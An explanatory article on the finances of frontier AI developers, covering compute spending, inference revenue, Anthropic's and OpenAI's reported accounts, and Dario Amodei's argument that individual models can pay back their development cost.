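# Training compute spending, inference revenue and the return on investment of frontier AI developers

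## How AI developers pay for computing and earn money from it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Computing power is usually their largest cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's finances, found enough data to break down 2025 spending at three developers. By its figures, computing took about 70% of the total at Anthropic, an estimate from press reports, and roughly 60% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which reported their spending in stock-market listing documents.

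Developers pay for much of this computing before they have anything to sell. Customers pay for the result later, in small amounts.

### Training and inference

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. It takes in and produces text as tokens, small units that are often a word or part of a word. To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, compares each predicted token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Further rounds, called post-training, use chosen examples and tasks with checkable answers to make the model useful as an assistant. The developer spends a large amount on training before any customer pays to use the finished model.

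The final training run is often the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. Researchers first test designs in many experiments, some of which fail, and use existing models to generate training data. Research compute is the computing used for experiments, data generation and training runs, which no customer pays for directly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and the rest to final training runs. The final run for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less computing than the run for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, but developing GPT-5 probably used more overall.

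Inference, or serving, means running the finished model, whose parameters no longer change, to answer requests. Chips read the tokens of the request and then produce the answer one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the model, so cost rises with use. Income mostly rises with use too. Businesses that build on a model typically pay per token, large firms sign contracts, and individuals pay a monthly subscription. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, business customers provide about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, while consumers provide most of OpenAI's.

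Only per-token pricing ties income exactly to use. Subscribers pay the same fee each month however much they use the service. Free users pay nothing, so serving them is closer to advertising than to a sale. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate from press reports that free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference computing in 2025.

Research and inference also draw on the same supply of chips, so a developer has to divide those chips between earning income now and building a better model later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

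### One dollar, from customer to chip maker

Fennick is an invented AI developer with sales of $100 million a year. It rents all its computers from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and charges others to use them. Fennick pays the provider $60 million a year for inference and $70 million for research compute. Salaries, marketing and offices cost another $30 million.

When a customer pays Fennick one dollar, 60 cents go to the cloud provider for serving. Suppose the provider spent $180 million on the building and machines that serve Fennick's customers, and expects to use them for five years. Then 36 of the 60 cents go towards recovering that cost, about 4 cents pay for electricity and upkeep, and 20 cents are the provider's profit before tax. The small share for electricity and upkeep is realistic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises a model in which a year's running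 costs are 2% to 3% of the cost of building a large AI data centre.

Most of the 36 cents repays money already paid to the makers of chips and servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the capital cost of a typical site, which would be about 25 of Fennick's 36 cents. The chip makers in turn pay their own suppliers, mostly for memory, which Epoch AI estimates at 63% of the component cost of an AI chip.

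The payments happen in the opposite order. The chip maker is paid first, when it delivers the chips. Installation then takes weeks or months. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, but only 12 to 16 million were probably in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The cloud provider recovers its spending through years of rent. Fennick pays for research months before the resulting model has any users.

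Counting research compute, Fennick pays the provider $1.30 for each dollar of sales, and its investors cover the difference. Sometimes the investor and the provider are the same company. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, both sell computing to Anthropic and own large stakes in it. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, points out that Anthropic uses part of their money to buy their cloud services, which leaves it unclear how much computing it would order from them if they had not invested. OpenAI has similar ties to Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, summarises press-reported accounts that close to half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, running the machines and giving OpenAI a share of the revenue.

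### Who owns the chips

The largest owners of clouds and data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five together own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone about a quarter. Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips, has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

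OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The cloud companies therefore record chip purchases as capital expenditure, which is money spent on assets that last more than a year. The developers record the rent as a running expense as they use the chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own their data centres, so the capital expenditure behind their models is mixed in with the parent company's other spending.

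Some AI developers both own computing power and rent it from or to others. Meta owns a great deal of computing power and has signed contracts to rent more. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, rents a whole data centre in Memphis and part of another to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI warns against treating its ownership figures as accounting data, because outside investors hold part of some data centres through joint ventures.

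### Reading a developer's accounts

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which excludes research. Fennick keeps $40 million of its $100 million in revenue after paying for inference, so its gross margin is 40%. Operating profit is what remains after all the costs of running the business, including research, but before interest and tax. Fennick spends another $70 million on research compute and $30 million on other costs, so it has an operating loss of $60 million even though each sale brings in more than it costs to serve.

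Analysts sometimes quote a profit that excludes research costs, which for Fennick is $10 million. Sevilla and colleagues estimated this profit for OpenAI over the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. They put the gross margin at about 30%, and the profit near zero after subtracting salaries and marketing.

Gross margin also depends on how a company records the cost of serving free users. If Fennick spends $20 million on inference for free users and records it as marketing, its gross margin rises to 60% while its operating loss stays at $60 million. The compute ratio, which Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", avoids this problem because it divides revenue by all computing and infrastructure expense in the same period, whatever the computing was for. Fennick's ratio is 100 divided by 130, or 0.77, so its revenue does not cover its computing expense.

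Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees times 12. If Fennick's sales grew all year and ended with $8 million of usage fees in 28 days and $3 million a month in subscriptions, its run rate would be $140 million, although it booked only $100 million that year. An unusually good month can also inflate the run rate, because its usage fees are multiplied by 13. Anthropic said its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, while its booked revenue for the third quarter was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, by Ehsan's calculation.

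Suppose Fennick buys the $180 million of equipment itself instead of renting for inference. Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its assumed useful life. Here it is $36 million a year for five years. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. The table compares renting and buying in Fennick's first year, leaving out interest and tax.

| $ million, first year | Fennick rents for inference | Fennick buys the machines |
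|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of serving | 60 | 40 (36 depreciation, 4 upkeep) |
| Gross margin | 40% | 60% |
| Research compute (rented) | 70 | 70 |
| Salaries, marketing, offices | 30 | 30 |
| Operating profit | −60 | −40 |
| Capital expenditure | 0 | 180 |
| Free cash flow | −60 | −184 |

Buying improves the operating result but triples the cash that Fennick needs in the first year. If nothing else changed, free cash flow in each later year would be minus $4 million with buying and minus $60 million with renting. The hyperscalers are also spending heavily upfront, on a much larger scale. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their combined capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, making their free cash flow negative.

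Return on invested capital (ROIC) is after-tax operating profit divided by the capital tied up in the business. In the version where Fennick rents, the cloud provider collects $60 million a year on the $180 million of equipment. After it deducts $40 million for depreciation and upkeep and pays an assumed 20% tax on the remaining $20 million, its after-tax profit is $16 million, a return of about 9% on the purchase price.

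The return depends on an assumption about how long the chips will stay useful. If they last three years, depreciation rises to $60 million a year and the provider loses $4 million on the same purchase price. Real estimates also depend heavily on this assumption. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, including financing, at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

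A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for future computing capacity, often whether or not the buyer uses it. If Fennick signs for five years at $60 million a year, it owes $300 million, but it records almost none of that as an expense until it receives the service. Its customers have not committed to spend a matching amount. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes Anthropic's position in the same terms. Developers sign anyway, partly because short-term capacity is expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million (company-stated, unaudited) mainly to a charge for donations and to $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which the company said costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

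### Three questions

Fennick makes 40 cents of gross profit on each dollar of revenue. A model earns back what it cost only if that profit repays the research done before the model existed, and does so before customers switch to something better.

The provider, which owns the data centre, earns its 9% return only if Fennick or another tenant pays $60 million in each of the five years.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI developers spend and earn. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through a journalist. DeepMind's costs are included in Alphabet's and are hard to separate, and Epoch AI's estimate of the computing DeepMind used at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic publishes quarterly figures, but its most quoted number, the run rate, is neither audited nor a forecast.

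## What the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when the company filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares on a US stock exchange. The first version covered the period up to the end of June, and an amended version filed on 2 November added the third quarter. Where the two differ, the figures below come from the amended version. Anthropic's 2026 figures are the company's own and are unaudited. OpenAI is still a private company. Its 2025 figures are audited, and its 2026 figures come from press reports about documents it gave to investors.

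### Anthropic's compute ratio by quarter

In late 2025 Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned. Two quarters later it earned about twice what it spent on computing, and then the ratio fell.

| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Compute expense ($bn) | Compute ratio | Added revenue per added dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | 0.67 to 0.69 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 | 6 to 8 |
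| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 | 3.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 | 1.25 |

The 2026 revenue figures, the third-quarter expense and the last two ratios come from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the amended prospectus. The rest are calculated. Compute expense was $18.808 billion over nine months and $9.863 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $8.945 billion for the first half. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the same first-half figure, taken from the first version of the prospectus. Second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion and the ratio of revenue to compute expense was 2.08, so compute expense was about $5.56 billion. That leaves about $3.39 billion for the first quarter, a ratio of about 1.40. A separate report in Quartz (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put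 first-quarter compute at 71 cents of each revenue dollar, a ratio of 1.41.

The figure for the end of 2025 is less certain. Anthropic booked $4.585 billion for the whole year and $2.545 billion in the first nine months, so fourth-quarter revenue was $2.04 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the ratio as both 67 cents of sales per dollar of infrastructure cost and an "efficiency ratio of 0.69". (S-1 is the regulator's name for this kind of prospectus.) Using one rather than the other changes the estimate of the quarter's compute expense by less than $0.1 billion.

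From the fourth quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew more than fivefold while compute expense nearly doubled. Revenue can grow faster than compute expense because part of that expense is for research, which need not grow when customers use the models more.

A developer needs a ratio of revenue to compute spending above 1 to break even, because it also pays salaries, marketing and other costs. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). About $7.7 billion of that, or 45 cents per dollar of revenue, went to expenses other than compute. That left at most 55 cents for compute, so Anthropic needed a ratio of about 1.82 to break even, and its ratio was 1.72. Without a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it would have needed only about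 1.5.

The last column of the table compares added revenue with added compute expense. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute expense by $4.3 billion, so each added dollar of compute came with $1.25 of added revenue, down from more than $3 one quarter earlier. These figures don't measure the return on the added compute, because some of the third quarter's compute went into models that had not yet gone on sale, and some of its revenue came from research that Anthropic had paid for months before. The column shows how quickly the overall ratio of revenue to compute expense can change. If Anthropic kept adding revenue and compute at 1.25 to 1, that ratio would drift down towards 1.25, which is too low to break even with the third quarter's other costs.

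### Why the ratio fell in the third quarter

Anthropic blames the price of the capacity it rented at short notice, which cost $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's compute expense. The passage of the amended prospectus that Rijo quotes doesn't give the extra cost as a percentage, but the accounts allow a rough bound on it.

At the second quarter's ratio of 2.08, Anthropic would have spent about $8.15 billion on compute to earn its third-quarter revenue. It spent $1.7 billion more. If high prices alone explained the difference, the capacity that cost $5.0 billion would have cost about $3.3 billion at long-term rates, a premium of roughly 50%. The premium would be higher still if Anthropic was already renting some short-term capacity in the second quarter.

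Nolan reports that contract discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that money back raises the ratio to 1.78, so the price cuts explain about a sixth of its fall. The premium would have to be about 40% to explain the rest.

Sales growth also slowed, from 144% in the previous quarter to 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' in practical quality, and mentions claims that usage is weak in summer. If customers arrive later than a developer planned for when it rented capacity, its ratio falls whatever price it pays for that capacity. The ratio would also fall if Anthropic had moved more of its chips to research. Expensive short-term capacity is a plausible main cause, but to explain the fall alone it would need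 to carry a premium of 40% to 50%, which is a lot.

Anthropic says the problem is temporary. It plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. If that is right, the ratio should recover even without faster sales growth.

Short-term compute also explains only part of the quarter's operating loss. The added revenue exceeded the added compute expense by about $1.1 billion, but other expenses rose by about $2.6 billion, including a $2.0 billion donation-matching charge. Without that charge, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even with the costly short-term compute.

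### Operating loss, net loss and adjusted profit

Three very different results for the same quarter appear in coverage of Anthropic.

| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | about 2.5 | Leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable charges |
| Operating loss | −0.567 | All costs of running the business |
| Net loss | −23.291 | Also counts $21.936 billion of changes in the value of notes and similar instruments |

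The net loss looks alarming mainly because of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's value rises, so does the value of the notes, and the company records that increase as a loss. Suppose investors lent Fennick, the invented developer, $10 million through a note that converts into 1% of the company. If Fennick's value rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, the note is worth $30 million, and Fennick records a loss of $20 million although it has paid out no money.

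Anthropic's value rose steeply in 2026, and its investors held many convertible notes. Amazon alone invested $8.0 billion through them between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Revaluing the notes accounted for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104.0 billion net loss over nine months, while its operating loss was $1.26 billion. Mowshowitz points out that the notes have in effect already converted, so the charge should matter little in future years.

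The adjusted result errs in the other direction. Anthropic leaves out the shares it gives to employees and the donation-matching charge because neither uses cash. But pay in shares is still a real cost, since it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company, and without it Anthropic would presumably have to pay higher salaries. The adjusted margin fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third. The amended prospectus supersedes earlier press reports of an 11% third-quarter margin, a figure Mowshowitz cites from Bloomberg. Adjusted profit still rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to about $2.5 billion, because sales were much larger.

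Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Shares and donations explain about $5.4 billion of the gap between that inflow and the $1.26 billion operating loss. Tully calculates free cash flow of about $3.45 billion for the first half, after capital expenditure of only $482 million. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand.

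Capital expenditure is this low because other companies buy the machines. One financing vehicle, which has about $35 billion of debt, bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece this together from the filings of four other companies. The low figure therefore does not mean that Anthropic's business needs little capital.

### OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025

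OpenAI's 2025 figures come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron saw the audited documents and says the Financial Times independently verified them. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites the newspaper's report that OpenAI spent $34 billion and had $13 billion in revenue.

| OpenAI, $ billion (audited) | 2024 | 2025 |
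|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI had an operating loss of $2.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.60 in 2025. Taken at face value, the accounts show its gross margin rising from 28% to 43%. Research and development cost more than its revenue in both years, so even a 100% gross margin would not have produced an operating profit.

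The "nearly 8X" in Zitron's headline refers to the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. Revaluation distorts this figure, as it does Anthropic's. In 2025 OpenAI booked $41.55 billion of losses on convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). Zitron links these losses to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The operating loss, which grew about 2.4 times, better reflects the cost of developing and selling models.

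The reported accounts do not list computing costs separately, but they show what OpenAI paid Microsoft, then its main supplier of computing. OpenAI booked $10.59 billion of these payments as research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly training costs, and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. Smaller items brought the total to $17.2 billion. Dividing OpenAI's revenue by that total gives a rough compute ratio of 0.76. The true ratio was lower if OpenAI rented much computing from other suppliers, and higher if some of the payments were for other things. Anthropic's ratio for the whole of 2025 was about 0.62. On this evidence, the two companies were in a similar position in 2025, with computing costs well above their revenue, but their positions diverged in 2026.

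A developer can book the cost of inference for free users as a cost of revenue or as marketing. OpenAI booked only $527 million of its Microsoft payments as sales and marketing, which weakly suggests that it counted most free use on Microsoft's machines as a cost of revenue. If so, the 43% margin is a fairly strict measure.

### OpenAI's losses and cash burn in 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports, from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, that the adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%.

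As at Anthropic, the adjusted figure excludes pay in shares, which cost $2.6 billion in the quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the Journal's reporting. Including it brings the operating loss to $13.5 billion, the figure given in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). This is the figure to compare with the audited accounts, which also include pay in shares. On that basis, OpenAI's operating loss fell from $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025 to $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026, a much smaller improvement than the adjusted $1.09 would suggest.

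| Q3 2026 | Anthropic (company-stated, unaudited) | OpenAI (press-reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.6 billion | −$13.5 billion |

The two companies grew at almost the same rate in the quarter, so growth alone does not explain the difference in their losses. From the second quarter to the third, OpenAI's costs, excluding stock-based pay, rose by about $4.1 billion and its revenue by $3.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each added dollar of cost. Anthropic's revenue rose by a little over a dollar for each added dollar of cost, based on its adjusted margins.

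Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends in a period than it receives from customers. Unlike an operating loss, it excludes pay in shares and includes money spent on equipment. OpenAI expects to burn about $45 billion in 2026, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site that draws on foreign press reports. That is $20 billion more than OpenAI had expected earlier in the year, while its revenue forecast rose by only about $5 billion. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the forecast implies an average of nearly $14 billion in each remaining quarter. Besides training and running models, OpenAI is spending on projects such as consumer devices and its own chip, Jalapeño.

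OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027 and that it will still burn $40 billion in cash. It therefore expects to need outside money for at least another year. It had about $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025.

### Why the compute ratio is not a gross margin

Compute took 48 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter, but the remaining 52 cents should not be assumed to be gross profit. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, made an inference of this kind before the prospectus was public, when it put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That is the share of revenue left after subtracting the 56 cents per dollar that Anthropic was then projecting for compute, according to Quartz. The projection also proved too high, since the actual figure was 48 cents.

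The method has two errors with opposite effects on the margin. Compute expense includes research compute, which gross margin excludes, and this lowers the calculated margin. The method also omits direct non-computing costs of serving customers, such as customer support or a cloud partner's fee when a company books that fee as a cost of revenue, and this raises the calculated margin. For this sort of reason, Sacra warns that the ratio "does not establish a gross margin".

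Fennick has a gross margin of 40% and a compute ratio of 0.77, but the two measures can change by very different amounts. If it doubles its $70 million of research compute, the ratio falls to 0.5 while the gross margin stays at 40%. If it then halves the cost of inference, the gross margin rises to 70%, but the ratio rises only to 0.59.

To estimate Anthropic's gross margin, an outsider therefore needs to know how the company splits its compute between research and serving customers. If half of third-quarter compute had gone to paying customers, serving them would have cost 29 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, leaving a margin of at most 71%. If three-quarters had gone to them, the margin would have been at most 56%. Both cases fit the same ratio of revenue to compute spending, 1.72.

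The compute ratio is even harder to inflate, because it stays the same if a developer books free users' inference as marketing or some serving as research. However, spending on research that may pay off later lowers the ratio, so a low ratio can mean either weak sales or heavy investment.

### Gross and net booking of cloud sales

Both companies sell some of their models through cloud providers, but they book those sales differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross booking). OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales, such as those through Microsoft (net booking).

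The accounting question is whether the company is the principal in a sale, meaning that it controls the service before the customer gets it, or an agent that arranges the sale for someone else. A principal books the whole price as revenue, while an agent books only its share. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected the US regulator to look closely at Anthropic's answer. Dina's comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, written after the amendment, still describes Anthropic as including sales through its cloud partners in its revenue.

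Suppose the provider keeps $20 of the $100, and the developer spends $50 on computing and $15 on everything else.

| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 80 |
| Provider's cut, booked as an expense | 20 | – |
| Compute | 50 | 50 |
| Other costs | 15 | 15 |
| Operating profit | 15 | 15 |
| Operating margin | 15% | 19% |
| Compute ratio | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Gross booking gives the same profit in dollars as net booking, but higher revenue, a higher compute ratio and a lower operating margin. The ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI therefore differ for reasons unrelated to how well either company uses its chips.

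The distortion can go the other way when the partner runs the machines, as Microsoft does when it sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. If Microsoft passes on $20 of the customer's $100 and pays for the computing itself, OpenAI gains $20 of revenue with no compute expense. Such sales raise OpenAI's ratio of revenue to compute expense even though it books them net.

How the two companies book sales through cloud partners probably does not explain most of the gap in revenue. To bring Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion down to OpenAI's $10 billion, the partners' share would have to equal 41% of Anthropic's total sales, including direct sales. If half of its sales went through partners, they would have to keep more than 80% of the revenue from those sales. Part of the gap could arise because OpenAI's revenue leaves out some of what customers pay Microsoft for OpenAI's models.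 Booking methods do not affect the difference in operating losses, since either method gives the same profit or loss in dollars.

### How fast compute spending grows

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. The companies' accounts fit both estimates reasonably well. Anthropic's compute expense for the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of the same months in 2025. OpenAI's total costs, of which compute is the largest part, grew 2.7 times in 2025, and its costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about 2.8 times those of an average quarter in 2025.

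Computing made up 56% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026, down from an estimated 70% in 2025. The share was roughly 60% in the audited 2025 accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. Without the donation-matching charge, Anthropic's third-quarter share would have been about 64%.

Revenue has to grow at these rates to keep up with compute spending. Fourfold a year is about 41% a quarter, and threefold is about 32%. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, enough to match the long-run trend in its compute spending, but its compute expense grew 78% that quarter. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third, and its run rate then stayed at about $50 billion through November. If OpenAI's compute spending rises by 32% in a quarter with no revenue growth, its compute ratio falls by about a quarter.

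## Whether a model earns back what it cost to develop

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can report losses like OpenAI's and Anthropic's even if every model it sells makes money, because each year's accounts combine the income from one model with the cost of developing a much more expensive successor.

### Amodei's examples

In August 2025 Amodei illustrated the argument with numbers on *Cheeky Pint*, Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast. In his example, a developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. It also spends $1 billion in 2024 on the next model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third. Each of the first two models earns twice what it cost, but the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

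This example leaves out inference. Amodei acknowledged that and asked Collison to assume that the models would still come out ahead with inference included. He included inference in an example he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In that example, a model costs $1 billion to train, and a year later it brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. Amodei said the company still loses money, because in the same year it spends $10 billion on the next model.

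Amodei stressed that these were illustrations, not Anthropic's figures. When Collison suggested that real models pay back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make a specific claim and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model.

The first example looks more profitable than it is because it leaves out the cost of inference. A model whose revenue is twice its development cost breaks even only at a gross margin of 50%. At the 30% margin that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI in late 2025, it would lose 40 cents for every dollar spent on developing it.

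### The arithmetic of growing development costs

Call the development cost of a model D. Suppose the model goes on sale the next year and returns kD in gross profit, so k is the number of dollars that come back for each dollar of development. Suppose also that development cost grows by a factor g each year, so the developer spends gD on the next model while selling this one. That year's result, before marketing and administration, is

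kD − gD = (k − g)D

A model earns back its cost if k is at least 1, but the company makes a profit only if k is larger than g. If g is larger, the company reports a loss even when every model earns back its cost. The loss grows by a factor of g every year because D does.

In Amodei's first example, k is 2 (if revenue is treated as gross profit) and g is 10, so each year's loss is eight times the previous year's development cost. In the February version, k is 3 and g is still 10, so the company loses $7 billion in the year its $1 billion model succeeds.

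The table extends the first example to a fourth year. By the end of 2025 the developer has lost $8.9 billion in total, and the result then depends on what happens to the $10 billion model and its successor.

| Fourth year ($ billion) | Gross profit | Spent on next model | Result for the year | Total since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost grows tenfold again | 20 | 100 | −80 | −88.9 |
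| Development cost stays at 10 | 20 | 10 | +10 | +1.1 |
| The 10 billion model fails and the developer stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8.9 |
| The 10 billion model fails and the developer tries again at the same cost | 0 | 10 | −10 | −18.9 |

If development cost stops growing, g falls to 1 and the yearly result becomes a profit of (k − 1)D, or $10 billion. One year of that profit covers all the earlier losses. An investor who believes that k is 2 and that growth will eventually stop can therefore see the losses as a sound investment.

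A failure does so much damage because the newest model is always the most expensive. If each model costs ten times as much as the last, the newest costs about nine times as much as all the earlier ones together. The two successful models in the example made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, which covers about a ninth of a $10 billion failure. With fourfold growth and the same k, the earlier profits would cover about a third of the failed model's cost. They would cover nearly all of it only if k were as large as g, which is also the condition for the company to break even each year. So a developer needs investors to absorb a failure unless it already meets that condition. The developer in the example would break even over the whole period if the $10 billion model returned $8.9 billion.

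Amodei's examples assume a year between spending and earning. With a shorter gap, a company can afford to increase development spending faster, because costs have less time to rise before the income arrives. If development costs grow fourfold a year and models go on sale six months after the spending, costs only double in between, so a k of 2 is enough to break even.

### Whether the profit survives when growth stops

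Amodei expects g to fall because development cost cannot outgrow the economy for long. He told Patel that the industry's computing power grows about threefold a year, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow 10% to 20%. He also expects diminishing returns, because the benefit of research rises roughly with the logarithm of spending. Beyond some point, a developer gains more by spending another $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers than on research.

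Amodei illustrated the steady state with a hypothetical developer that spends $100 billion a year on computing. It uses half to serve customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half for research, leaving a profit of $50 billion. In the terms used above, gross profit is $100 billion, D is $50 billion, k is 2 and g is 1.

Patel objected that the profit depends on having a better model than anyone else. He said a developer that stopped training new models would profit for about two months and then lose its margins. Amodei replied that developers would keep spending about the same amount on each new model while their algorithms kept improving. He also argued that competition should not push margins to zero, because high entry costs would keep the number of competitors small and models differ from each other more than cloud services do. Patel doubted this because improvements in AI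 algorithms spread between companies unusually quickly. Amodei conceded that there could be an exception if AI systems become able to develop models by themselves, because that ability could spread through the whole economy.

The disagreement is about whether k stays the same when g falls. The formula treats them as independent, but they probably aren't. A developer that levels off its spending alone soon has an older model than its rivals and earns less from it. If all developers level off together, for example because nobody can buy more chips, each could keep its position, though weaker competitors might still catch up because the leaders would no longer be outspending them by a wider margin each year. A fall in g therefore helps a developer most when it affects everyone and its rivals stay behind.

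### GPT-5 as a test

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5. Outsiders have revenue and cost figures only for OpenAI as a whole, so the study covers everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion at the end of the year. If revenue grew steadily between those points, it totaled about $6 billion over the four months. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 gross margin on inference computing at 33%, which implies that it spent $8.8 billion running its models that year. Allocating that spending in proportion to revenue puts $4.1 billion in the four months, and other computing equipment adds $0.2 billion. Gross profit was therefore around $2 billion, a margin of about 30%.

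Sevilla and colleagues tested how much errors in these inputs could matter with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with many random combinations of plausible values. The gross margin was between 25% and 45% in 90% of the results. The margin after salaries, marketing and administration had a central estimate of −5% and a range of −30% to 10%. Sevilla and colleagues left out of both figures the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly paid to Microsoft, because they treated it as a division of profit between two companies and not a general cost of running models. For OpenAI, the payment was a further cost of about $1.2 billion.

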